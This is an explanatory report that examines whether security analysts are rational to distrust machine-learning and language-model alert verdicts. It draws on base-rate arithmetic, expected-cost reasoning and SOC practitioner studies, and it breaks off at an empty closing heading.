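# Is security analysts' skepticism of machine-learning detections rational?

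## Security alerts, machine-learning verdicts and what counts as rational distrust

Security analysts watch an organization's computers for signs of attack, mostly by reviewing activity that software has flagged as suspicious. A growing share of this software uses machine learning to select what to flag. Analysts often distrust its alerts, so they re-check, postpone or overrule them. Whether this distrust is rational depends on how often the software is right and on the consequences of acting on its verdicts, checking them and ignoring them.

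### From sensor to analyst

The team that does this work is a security operations center (SOC). MITRE, an American not-for-profit that runs research centers for the government, describes the job in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) as monitoring, detecting, analyzing, responding to and recovering from cyber attacks. There are thousands of SOCs, and no two are organized in quite the same way. Some companies staff their own, while others hire a provider that watches many customers at once and notifies them when something looks wrong.

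An alert starts at a sensor, which is any program that records or inspects activity, such as a firewall, the antivirus program on a laptop, the log of a web server, or an intrusion detection system that reads network traffic. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that alerts followed much the same route in each. The sensors send their records to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which puts them into a common format, links related ones, raises an alert when the combination matches a condition someone has set, and ranks the alerts. A junior analyst then makes the first decision, known as triage, which is whether to close the alert or escalate it to someone more senior for a longer look. Some practitioners call the sensor's notice an "alert" and the SIEM's an "alarm", but this report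 uses "alert" for both.

Many alerts come from a rule that a person wrote. One interviewee described a rule that searches traffic for words from database commands, because attackers enter such commands into web forms. A customer of the interviewee's SOC sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the command that deletes a table from a database, so the rule worked as written and set off an alert at every sale.

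No person writes the rule behind a machine-learning detection. Axelsson (2000) made a similar distinction in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In signature detection, someone decides in advance what bad behavior looks like. In anomaly detection, at least in its early versions, the system learned a user's normal behavior and flagged departures from it. Anomaly detection could catch attacks that nobody had yet described, but a patient attacker might train the system to accept the attack as normal. Other models learn from examples that people have labelled malicious or benign. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) trained two standard models of this kind on a public collection of network traffic. Each model gives every connection a score between 0 and 1.

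When a rule misfires, the analyst can read it, find the condition that matched and ask for a rewrite. A machine-learning model adds up many small weights, and the analyst sees only a label or a score. This is a difference of degree, though. Some of the practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed complained that their conventional intrusion detectors were black boxes too.

Large language models now issue verdicts too, usually after another tool has raised an alert. They search the logs around the alert and assess whether it needs a person. *CORTEX* (2025) contrasts this with older triage automation, which learned to rank or close alerts from analysts' past decisions. Microsoft offers a language-model agent that began by analyzing suspicious emails users had reported. The agent resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it classifies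 the alert as malicious. It writes out its reasons, and analysts can change the classification. Such products are spreading. In November 2026 Microsoft also released Perception, a platform that coordinates AI agents for security operations, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*.

Machine-learning verdicts here include both a detector's verdict on an event and a language model's verdict on an alert. Language models also close alerts on their own. An analyst can doubt a verdict of "malicious", or doubt a verdict of "benign" and reopen the alert the model closed.

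### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A test of such agents supplies counts on which the basic terms are easy to define. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity that included a multi-stage attack, and had language-model agents close or escalate 1,247 of the resulting alerts. In AIDA, their own design, one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a judge settles the matter. The rates they report for AIDA imply these counts:

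| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | 218 | 7 | 225 |
| Benign | 12 | 1,010 | 1,022 |
| Total | 230 | 1,017 | 1,247 |

The *base rate* is the share of all examined events that are malicious, here 225 of 1,247 (18%). The *detection rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of malicious events that the tool flags, here 218 of 225 (96.9%). The *false positive rate* is the share of benign events that it flags, here 12 of 1,022 (1.2%). *Precision* is the share of flagged events that are malicious, here 218 of 230 (94.8%). One minus precision, here 5.2%, is the share of the tool's alerts that are false.

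A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence points to an attack. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is malicious than if it is benign. For an escalation by AIDA, it is 96.9% divided by 1.2%, or about 83 using the unrounded percentages. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an attack after the verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Multiplying odds of 225 to 1,022 by 83 gives about 18 to 1, which matches the 218 and 12 in the table's first column.

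A tool's precision depends heavily on the base rate in the place where it runs. Eighteen percent is a very high base rate. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues could connect only about 0.01% of network alerts at the SOC of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications with a successful attack. A later section covers Axelsson's calculation of how such a low base rate affects precision.

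AIDA's figures also need some caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this sample came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule fired on anything benign. Anyone who knew that could have beaten AIDA by sorting the alerts by rule. The agents did not have this information, and the five more ordinary designs that Tsegai and colleagues ran on the same alerts missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When a search for activity surrounding an attack alert found nothing, four of those five designs closed the alert at least 88% of the time, although one empty search does not establish that there was no such activity.

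Many tools give a score as well as a label, which makes *calibration* important, meaning how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the verdicts it scores at 90% are right. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gave every alert in the table an 18% chance of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone pick out the attacks. A model can also rank alerts well while scoring them all too high. *Drift* is change over time in attacks or normal activity that makes a trained model less accurate or less well calibrated. One analyst in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues recalled a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool someone had installed without telling the team. A model trained on the previous month's traffic would probably have flagged it too.

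Some alerts don't fit neatly into a table of right and wrong verdicts. A *benign trigger* is an alert whose condition matched, but for a legitimate reason. For example, a rule may correctly find an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. Such an alert counts as benign here because there is no attack, even though the rule worked. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of their alerts as benign triggers. An attack that fails counts as malicious here, although catching it may matter little. Yang and colleagues found that at least 27% of the alerts were failed attempts, so their 0.01% figure would be thousands of times larger if it included them.

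The literature uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. Axelsson defines it as the false positive rate, as Erbacher (2022) points out in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, and *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) treats the two terms as synonyms. But Axelsson also writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, which can only mean that half of the alarms are false. Stallings (2014), in *The Base Rate Fallacy*, a textbook appendix, uses "rate of false alarms" in this second sense. In one of his examples, 1% of people have a disease, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. The test's false positive rate is 0.1%, but its "rate of false alarms" is 9%.

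### Doubting, checking and dismissing

Calling an analyst skeptical can mean that the analyst thinks a verdict is probably wrong, insists on checking it, or *overrides* it (dismisses it or acts against it). Each of these can be reasonable without the others, and much of the argument over whether skepticism is rational goes wrong because people confuse them.

Doubt without dismissal is close to being the normal condition of the job. One of the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed put the share of false positives at 99% and added, "but we still have to look at them." (The remark was about alarms in general. Of the 20 people who answered the study's survey, only two used machine-learning tools.)

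Analysts can check a detection without distrusting the detector. An analyst who is 95% sure that an attacker controls a server may still reasonably spend five minutes on the logs before taking the server offline in the middle of the working day. Sometimes checking is a matter of policy. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, analysts were told to treat the assistant's output as decision support before they knew from experience how often it erred.

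An analyst can also dismiss an alert they believe is accurate. For example, a hostile scan of a web server is a real attack attempt, but the analyst may have nothing to do if the server has no weakness the scan could find.

The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target shows why the distinction matters. Attackers installed malware that stole customers' credit card data. A detection tool that had cost Target $1.6 million flagged the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been skeptical of the alarm, and they note that staff had switched off the tool's automatic deletion of suspicious files. The team may have had good reason to doubt any single alarm. Switching off automatic deletion is common and defensible, since a wrong deletion can halt a business, but failing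 to follow up on the alarm is much harder to defend.

### What makes each decision rational

The standard for rational distrust here is expected loss, given what the analyst could know at the time. Dismissing an alert can therefore be reasonable even if the alert turns out to have been an attack.

Let p be the probability that an event is malicious. Let R be the *cost ratio*: the cost of missing an attack divided by the cost of wrongly treating a benign event as an attack. Count the second cost as one unit, so that a miss costs R units. Treating the event as malicious then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and letting it go has an expected cost of p × R. Treating it as malicious is the cheaper choice when

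p > 1/(1 + R).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Chowdhury and Tanvir take a miss to be ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.0909. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is about 0.001. The same reasoning applies outside security. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* treats the general problem of decisions in which some errors are worse than others. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) applies the reasoning to intrusion detection, on the ground that a false alarm is far less harmful than an undetected intrusion. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use expected cost to work out how best to operate a detector.

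"Probably wrong" is therefore a poor reason to ignore a verdict. An event with p = 0.3 and R = 10 is more likely benign than malicious, but letting it go has an expected loss of 3 units, while treating it as an attack has an expected loss of 0.7. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts who escalate only when the tool's raw score reaches 0.7, and these analysts missed many more attacks. The simulation shows the effect of that rule, but not how common such behavior is among real analysts. Here p is the analyst's best estimate from all the available evidence, of which the tool's score is one part.

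An analyst can usually check an alert before deciding whether to act on it or dismiss it. A check is worth making when it costs less than p, the probability that the alert is real, times the loss it would avert. If a check takes $20 of an analyst's time and would avert a $100,000 loss from a real attack, it is worth making at any p above 0.0002. An alert that is 98% likely to be false is therefore still worth checking, because its p of 0.02 means the check averts an expected loss of $2,000, a hundred times its cost.

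Suppose the analyst can also isolate the machine, which costs $5,000 if nothing is wrong with it. R is then 20, and isolating without a check beats closing the alert only when p is above 1/21, or 4.8%. At a p of 2%, the analyst should neither isolate the machine nor close the alert without checking. A check can now also prevent needless isolation, which is worth (1 − p) × $5,000. That exceeds the $20 cost of the check until p reaches 99.6%, so checking is the best choice anywhere between 0.02% and 99.6%. Because this range is so wide, an analyst who checks every alert within it may trust the tool a great deal or hardly at all.

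The example assumes the check is quick and always right. If the check catches only half the attacks, the lower limit doubles to 0.04%. The upper limit falls if the attack spreads while the analyst reads logs.

The same calculation applies to verdicts of "benign". Of the 1,017 alerts that AIDA closed, 7 (about 0.7%) were attack-related. Re-checking them all at $20 each would be worthwhile if missing an attack alert cost more than about $2,900. Most of the attack alerts in that sample came from scans of a web server, and missing a scan may well cost less.

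This reasoning assumes that an analyst has time to check the alerts. The supercomputing center's SOC has nine members, and its network monitor alone raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though an automatic system has dealt with some of them since 2020. When time is short, checking one alert means leaving another unchecked. It is then sensible to rank alerts by p times the avertable loss, allow for how long each check takes, and work down the list until the hours run out. This raises the probability at which an alert is worth checking. Suppose a team can make 400 checks a day, and the 400th alert on its list carries an expected loss of $3,000. Where $100,000 is at stake, the cut-off is now 0.03 instead of 0.0002, so the alert that was 98% likely to be false goes unread. The analyst is not making a mistake by skipping it, but the employer may be making one if another analyst would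 cost less than the expected losses from the unread alerts.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists cruder ways analysts cope, such as suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming by severity. A severity label at best approximates the size of the loss, and it leaves out p. Ranking by p requires an estimate for alerts nobody has read yet, and often the only one available is the tool's own score. An analyst without time to read every alert therefore has to decide how much to trust that score.

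On one view, a machine-learning verdict is worth little because attacks are rare, scores lose their meaning as conditions change and vendors exaggerate their claims, so analysts are right to distrust the tools. On the other view, analysts distrust them more than the evidence warrants, because people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them (*algorithm aversion*), and so lose useful information.

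## What analysts say about machine-learning detections

People who work in SOCs say they distrust machine-learning detections mainly because too many are wrong and because it is hard to find out why the tool raised them. They make much the same complaints about older tools. Since language models arrived, practitioners have also begun to worry that analysts will trust the tools too much.

### Wrong verdicts and opaque scores

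The most direct evidence on the first two complaints comes from *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023). They interviewed 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022. Only two had the job title of analyst. Seven were managers, and the others were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems to find their weaknesses. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools.

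Mink and colleagues found that accuracy matters to practitioners at least as much as explainability, although researchers who work on explaining models have tended to assume that practitioners reject machine learning because it is a black box. Ten of the 18 participants said that a tool's accuracy affects whether they choose it. Seventeen mentioned some weakness in the accuracy of machine-learning tools, though 15 also mentioned a strength. Among the weaknesses, they complained most about false positives. One manager said that customers annoyed by the false positive rate throw the tool out at once. Mink and colleagues stress accuracy as the obstacle to adoption, but their counts for usability are similar. Ten participants named it as a factor in choosing a tool, and 13 thought machine-learning tools were poor at it.

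Participants would discard a tool for its false positives but not for the attacks it missed, since every tool misses some. This looks odd if a miss costs ten or a thousand times as much as a false alarm. Some participants said they run several tools so that one catches what another misses, which is sensible if the tools miss different attacks. A developer argued that an attacker has to get in only once, so it hardly matters which kind of tool fails. That argument is weaker, because a tool that misses fewer attacks makes each attempt less likely to succeed. A simpler explanation may be that the team has to check every false positive but may never learn of a miss.

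The usability complaints were mostly about what to do with an alert. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine" light, which signals that something is wrong but leaves someone to find out what. A researcher said that a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous, because they want to be either right or wrong. This is misplaced as an objection to the model, because a detector that reports its uncertainty is more useful than one that doesn't, provided its confidence scores are well calibrated. Another manager wanted such scores so that the team could manually investigate anything below 70%.

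A confidence figure can also create distrust by never changing. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six analysts from US Navy SOCs use two tools on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses while testers attacked it. One tool, a commercial detector, scored files from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious) and displayed a confidence level next to each score. The confidence level was always 100%. One analyst found this suspicious and asked why anyone should trust the score. It was reasonable to distrust the confidence level, since a number that never varies cannot help anyone tell reliable scores from unreliable ones. But the constant figure was not evidence that the scores were wrong, and the same analyst remarked that they seemed accurate.

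The other tool, Situ, scored network traffic by how unusual it was. The researchers explained the scores beforehand, but only one of the six analysts later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them. Some analysts did not realize that unusual traffic can be harmless. On average, 57% of the conclusions analysts drew with Situ were false, meaning they had mistaken harmless activity for an attack. Poor understanding of a score can therefore lead people to trust it too much as well as too little.

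The six analysts were still keen to have both tools. When Oesch and colleagues asked whether they would use them at work, all the comments about Situ and about nine in ten of those about the file detector were positive. Some of this enthusiasm may have been politeness. The Navy employed the analysts and sponsored the study, and three of the study's eight authors had co-written an earlier paper presenting Situ.

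### Machine learning or noisy alerts in general

Much of this distrust would exist without machine learning, since most of what Alahmadi and colleagues heard concerned conventional tools. In their survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Eighteen thought that detection needs a human in the loop. But only six agreed that current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed.

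An incident responder, one of the interviewees who called conventional intrusion detectors black boxes, said it was hard to respect a tool that did not show why it had fired. The responder did respect alarms that combine evidence from several sources. Analysts often write the rules for these alarms themselves to suit the network they monitor.

Several participants in the study by Mink and colleagues found rules easier to interpret than models, but less so when the rule was complicated and somebody else had written it. A manager described staff hurrying to find the author of a signature to ask what it meant. A researcher said that checking a rule for errors was basically the same as checking a model, since both meant running it on historical data.

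So some of the hostility is really toward alerts that someone else designed and nobody explained. Analysts may respect their own rules because those rules fit the network better, or simply because people like what they have made, and the interviews do not show which. Analysts also check alerts that don't come from machine learning. One manager reported knowing no one who reacts to an alert, from any tool, without investigating first.

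Some objections do apply specifically to machine learning. Alahmadi and colleagues asked their interviewees why so few SOCs used it, and heard four reasons:

- skepticism about machine learning in commercial products
- the lack of any body that certifies models for use on government networks
- the lack of historical data to train on
- false positives.

The first and last came from the same analyst, who reasoned that a model learns what is normal, but people do not do the same things every day. Mink's participants also said that false positives are harder to control and fix in a model than in a narrowly written rule. An engineer can repair a rule by adding a clause, but repairing a model means collecting many examples of the case it got wrong and retraining it.

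These are good reasons to expect a model's mistakes to last longer, but not to doubt an alert from a model with a good record on the network in question. None of these studies compared practitioners' reactions to rule-based and machine-learning alerts with the same error rate, so it is also unclear whether the words "machine learning" lower trust by themselves.

A tool's false-positive count depends partly on what people call a false positive. Practitioners in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished benign triggers from *false alarms*, where nothing relevant to security happened. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the "99%" of false positives in their title were benign triggers. They base this on what practitioners, particularly one incident responder, told them. But the alerts that Yang and colleagues classified suggest that benign triggers are common elsewhere too.

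The distinction matters because a false alarm calls for a better detector, while a benign trigger calls for someone to tell the tool about a local arrangement. The line is less clear with a model than with a rule, where anyone can check whether the condition matched. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager reports that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. This looks more like a false alarm, because the model's task was to determine whether the transfers were suspicious in that company, and it got this wrong. One could also call it a benign trigger, since large encrypted transfers at night do fit the pattern of theft.

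The difference between a false alarm and a benign trigger matters much less to an analyst deciding whether to open the next alert, because neither is an attack and both take time to check. If 99 of a tool's last 100 alerts were harmless, the analyst has reason to expect the next one will be too, even if the tool has worked as its makers intended.

Some practitioners do not regard false positives as a serious problem. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight SOC analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue for them. (According to the paper's introduction, nobody considered them a major issue, but the percentages in its results imply that three people did.) The most common complaint was that the SOC could not see all the devices on the network it was supposed to protect.

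This seems to contradict Alahmadi and colleagues, who designed their interviews partly to look into the disagreement. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Alahmadi's survey asked whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu and colleagues looked for the issues that hold a SOC back. The number of managers in the earlier sample does not explain the disagreement, since two of the ten managers named false positives as an issue and only one of the eight analysts did. All of Kokulu's participants corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and one manager was pleased with how well the team did this. Another warned that a team can tune away every false positive but will then miss real attacks.

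False positives can be frequent without being a major problem if tuning keeps them tolerable. But practitioners complain that a machine-learning model is much harder to tune than a rule.

### From false positives to missed attacks

With language models, the main worry is instead that people will rely on them too much. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, and published the results in August 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who attack their own organization to test it. They rated five risks of using language models in a SOC: invented information, bias, drift, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let a real attack through. One head of security said,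 "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves, which may have made it more prominent, although participants had voiced concerns before they saw the list.

Most of the participants wanted language models to lean toward false positives and have a person make the final check. This is nearly the opposite of what Mink and colleagues heard a few years earlier, but practitioners need not have changed their minds about how bad each kind of error is. A detector adds alerts to the queue, so its false positives take up an analyst's time. A language model that sorts alerts can also remove them from the queue, and then its worst mistake is to close an alert about a real attack. Someone who thinks a miss is far worse than a wasted check could consistently want fewer false positives from the detector and more caution from the language model.

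Practitioners attributed over-reliance mainly to people and only secondarily to the technology. A SOC manager predicted that after the model had done well for a while, somebody would skip a review because it was easier, and skipping would become a habit that nobody noticed. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify the output, citing time pressure, exhaustion, and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. If they are right about the explanations, providing them is an imperfect remedy for distrust, because a fluent explanation can lead analysts to trust a wrong verdict.

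Despite these worries, many participants were willing to adopt the models. They said that competitors were doing so and that defenders had to keep pace with attackers. One large company already used a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places in too short a time to travel between them. An analyst defended automatic responses, arguing that delay is more dangerous than wrongly locking an account, which an administrator can unlock the next day. Most of the others would accept help with writing reports or summarizing threat information, but did not want a model to make the core decisions about detection and incident analysis.

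In this study, distrust limits what people let the tool do but doesn't stop them from using it. It is uncertain how far this holds outside the sample, because Thurner and colleagues excluded people with no experience of language models, and volunteers for a study of language models are probably more interested in them than most. German public research funds paid for most of the work, with some support from a company, nicos AG.

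Larger surveys confirm that use has spread, but provide less evidence about trust. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of the 444 respondents to a survey published in June used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's operations. SOC analysts were the largest group of respondents, though SANS Institute counts only 86 of them. Crowley warns that an analyst who trusts a bad tool is a bigger risk than the tool itself, but gives no figure for how often analysts accept a wrong answer.

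SANS sells security training, and Crowley teaches its machine-learning course, so both have an interest in the conclusion that analysts need more skill. Vendors including Horizon3.ai and Elastic also circulate the report, and Elastic repeats the warning on its page *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026). The warning is slightly more credible because it doesn't obviously help sell AI tools.

Another survey, by SOC-CMM (a scheme for assessing how mature a SOC is), collected answers from roughly 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March 2026. According to Cybersensus, 10% said that AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% said some value or none. These results are lukewarm, but they are weak evidence of distrust, because "some value" and "none" are very different answers and a team might get little value from an accurate tool that cost too much or arrived without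 training.

In *Cybersecurity Operations*, part of a 2026 survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 92% of security professionals say they must understand how a defensive tool makes decisions before they can trust it. Seventy-four percent say they are limiting what AI may do on its own until its explanations improve, yet 89% say they already have good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% gave both answers. Either they want something more than an explanation, or they tended to agree with whatever statement the survey put to them. Figures like these deserve little weight, because the seller has an interest in the results and because it is easy to agree that one should understand a tool before trusting it.

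### Attitudes and error rates

These studies record what practitioners think of their tools, which may differ from how the tools perform. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one participant said one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another said 50 in every 200 were legitimate. Both may have been right about their own SOC, but the researchers checked neither figure against SOC records. Oesch and colleagues compared analysts' conclusions with attacks the research team had staged, but their study covered only six people and a little over an hour with each tool.

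Some of the opinions also come from people with little experience of the tools they are judging. Four of the 18 participants in the study by Mink and colleagues were familiar only with rule-based tools. One of them was the manager who wanted a human to be the "final button pusher" and cited science fiction as a reason to dislike automation. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed had all used language models, but many of their fears were about uses they had not tried. About half blamed unreliable output on the poor information SOCs give the models, but Thurner and colleagues caution that security experts may misjudge why a language model fails. The models also improved during the 16 months of interviews, so a complaint from early 2025 may no longer have been true by the end.

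Analysts' accounts also depend on memory. An analyst who says that nearly all of a tool's alerts are false may be describing its usual performance or remembering one terrible week. Someone has to count the alerts to find out which.

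## Base rates and why most alerts are false

Most security alerts are false because attacks are rare. A detector that seldom mistakes harmless activity for an attack will still raise more false alerts than true ones if nearly everything it examines is harmless. Analysts therefore have a reason to doubt alerts even from a good detector. People often overlook how rare attacks are and judge a detector by its accuracy alone, an error known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

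### Axelsson's calculation

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Among all the events a tool examines, a share b × d are attacks that it flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless events that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

By Bayes' theorem, when attacks are rare, most alerts are true only if the false-positive rate (f) is less than about the base rate of attacks (b) times the detection rate (d). If one event in 50,000 is an attack, even a detector that catches every attack must flag fewer than one in 50,000 harmless events for most of its alerts to be true.

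Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the first version of his 2000 article, applied the formula to an imaginary site with a few dozen computers and about as many users. The computers write a million audit records a day, which are log entries of what users and programs do. There are two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million are therefore malicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Precision then depends on the detector as follows:

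| False positive rate | Precision if it detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |

The 2% is quicker to calculate if the detector treats every ten records as one event and so examines 100,000 events a day. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so at most about 2% of its alarms (2 out of 102) are true.

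The result depends mainly on the base rate and the false positive rate. Axelsson guessed that there were two intrusions a day, and with ten, precision would rise from 2% to 9%. He gave the detection rate much less weight. Halving it roughly halves precision when precision is low, but a useful detector can't improve its detection rate by much more than a factor of two, while false positive rates vary far more. Axelsson compared published test results with his target of 1 in 100,000 and found several detectors with false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

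He also assumed a single false positive rate for all alarms, which makes every alarm equally credible, but analysts usually know that some alarms are more credible than others. Suppose 90 of the day's 102 alarms come from a detector that is never right, and the other 12 come from one that is right twice. Overall precision is still 2%, but the second detector's precision is 17%.

The rarity of attacks sets a very high standard for detectors, but a detector's quality determines whether it meets that standard. In the table, cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold raises precision from 2% to 67%. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, a 2026 paper on how teams narrow their detection rules, is therefore only half right when it credits Axelsson with showing that the problem is structural and not a matter of rule quality.

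### What working SOCs have measured

Field data support Axelsson's point about unfiltered alerts. Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alerts that the supercomputing center's SOC recorded between April 2018 and July 2022, and classified the 14.4 million from the last 20 months. Only 1,114 of these, about 0.01%, belonged to successful attacks. Others were failed attempts or benign triggers, and 24% remained unexplained. Some of the unexplained alerts may have been attacks that nobody noticed.

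The 0.01% comes from three attacks. In one of them, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other machines, which set off 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts. Without that incident, the share would have been about one in a million. The figure is good evidence that true alerts were very rare at this SOC, but it isn't a basis for predicting next year's share.

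*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from a commercial SOC. Over 390 days, network rules produced about 30 million alerts at two of its customers, a large educational institution and an IT company. The SOC reported 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. One incident can set off many alerts, so this ratio isn't quite a measure of precision. The alert count also includes alerts from rules that the SOC had suppressed for being too noisy, so its analysts never faced all 30 million.

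The share is far higher among alerts that reach an analyst after filtering. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes six months of alerts at Sophos, a security company that monitors many customers' networks. After Sophos removed duplicates and applied filtering rules, 1,202,868 alerts remained. Analysts put 161,886 of them (13%) into an investigation, meaning that they considered the threat real enough to need further review.

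A detector based on a language model did better still at Uber, where it monitors the AI agents that employees use for programming and other work. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as true, 17% as correct but not malicious (mostly the company's own security tests) and 49% as false. The most common true alert was for an exposed password or other credential, and such exposure is often accidental.

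These percentages don't show that the language model is a better detector than the rules. A "real" alert meant a successful break-in at the supercomputing center, a case worth investigating at Sophos, and a confirmed security problem at Uber. The tools also monitored different things, and exposed credentials are much more common than break-ins.

Laboratory tests usually give higher precision than any of these, partly because they contain a higher proportion of attacks. The Uber detector raised no false alarms on a benchmark with 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones. But a detector with a false positive rate of 1.1% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none on 260 harmless tasks. In production, the Uber detector processes over 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate would mean more than 100 false alarms daily.

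The language-model design AIDA had a precision of 94.8% on a sample in which 18% of the alerts were attack-related. If only one alert in 10,000 were attack-related, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of 0.8%. For this reason, *I2C-GRPO* (2026), which tests another language-model triage system on a set with 29% malicious alerts, reports the false positive rate as well as precision. The false positive rate does not depend on how many attacks the test contains, but it can change if the harmless activity in real use differs from that in the test.

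### Low precision and low information

An analyst at Axelsson's site who receives an alert from the detector with 2% precision should think it is probably false. The alert is still very informative, because it raises the chance that the event was part of an intrusion from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 51. It multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate of 1 divided by the false positive rate of 0.001, or 1,000.

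If checking an event costs $20, an analyst who picked events at random would spend about $1 million for each malicious event found. Checking only the events that the detector flags would reduce this to about $1,020.

The cost rule gives the same answer for a single alert. In the earlier example, a $20 check that would avert a $100,000 loss was worth making at any probability above 0.0002. The event's probability was a tenth of that threshold before the alert and is about a hundred times the threshold afterwards. Dismissing the alert without checking it would therefore be a mistake. Isolating the machine without checking would also be a mistake, unless a missed attack costs more than 50 times as much as a needless isolation.

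*SherAgent* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 102 alerts would take over 25 hours, and Axelsson's site has only one security officer, who probably has other duties. The officer will have to leave most of the alerts uninvestigated, but should still use them to decide which events to check first.

Precision can still be low enough to justify dismissing an alert. At the supercomputing center, precision averaged 0.01%, so an alert with $100,000 at stake would carry an expected loss of $10, half the cost of checking it. Analysts there would be right to close an alert if they knew only that the monitor had raised it.

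Analysts usually know more than the base rate, however. On the night of the database break-in, the compromised server set off 1,100 alerts in under four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour window. An analyst who judged each alert separately by the 0.01% base rate would have closed all of them. But the burst was strong evidence that something was wrong, even though 1,069 of the alerts were of the same kind and so were not independent. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11.

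An analyst can therefore wait for more evidence instead of acting on an alert or dismissing it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this choice as a problem of timing: responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the defender has to decide how long to wait before acting. In simulations, a simple waiting rule did better than two common policies, one of which is to act after a fixed number of signals. However, a real intruder can keep working while the defender waits.

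In 1999 Axelsson wrote that low precision would soon teach a security officer to "safely ignore all alarms", but in the 2000 version he replaced "safely" with "(un)safely". The later wording is better, because alarms can be useful even when each one is probably false. His prediction was a conjecture based on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, since nobody had yet run an experiment with security alerts like the one reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023).

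Conversely, verdicts of "benign" can be almost always right and still carry no information. A program that called every event at Axelsson's site benign would be right 99.998% of the time, but its verdicts would not change the odds that a given event was an attack. A lack of alerts also does not prove that a network is safe. Four of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert records set off no relevant network alert.

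### Choosing what to count

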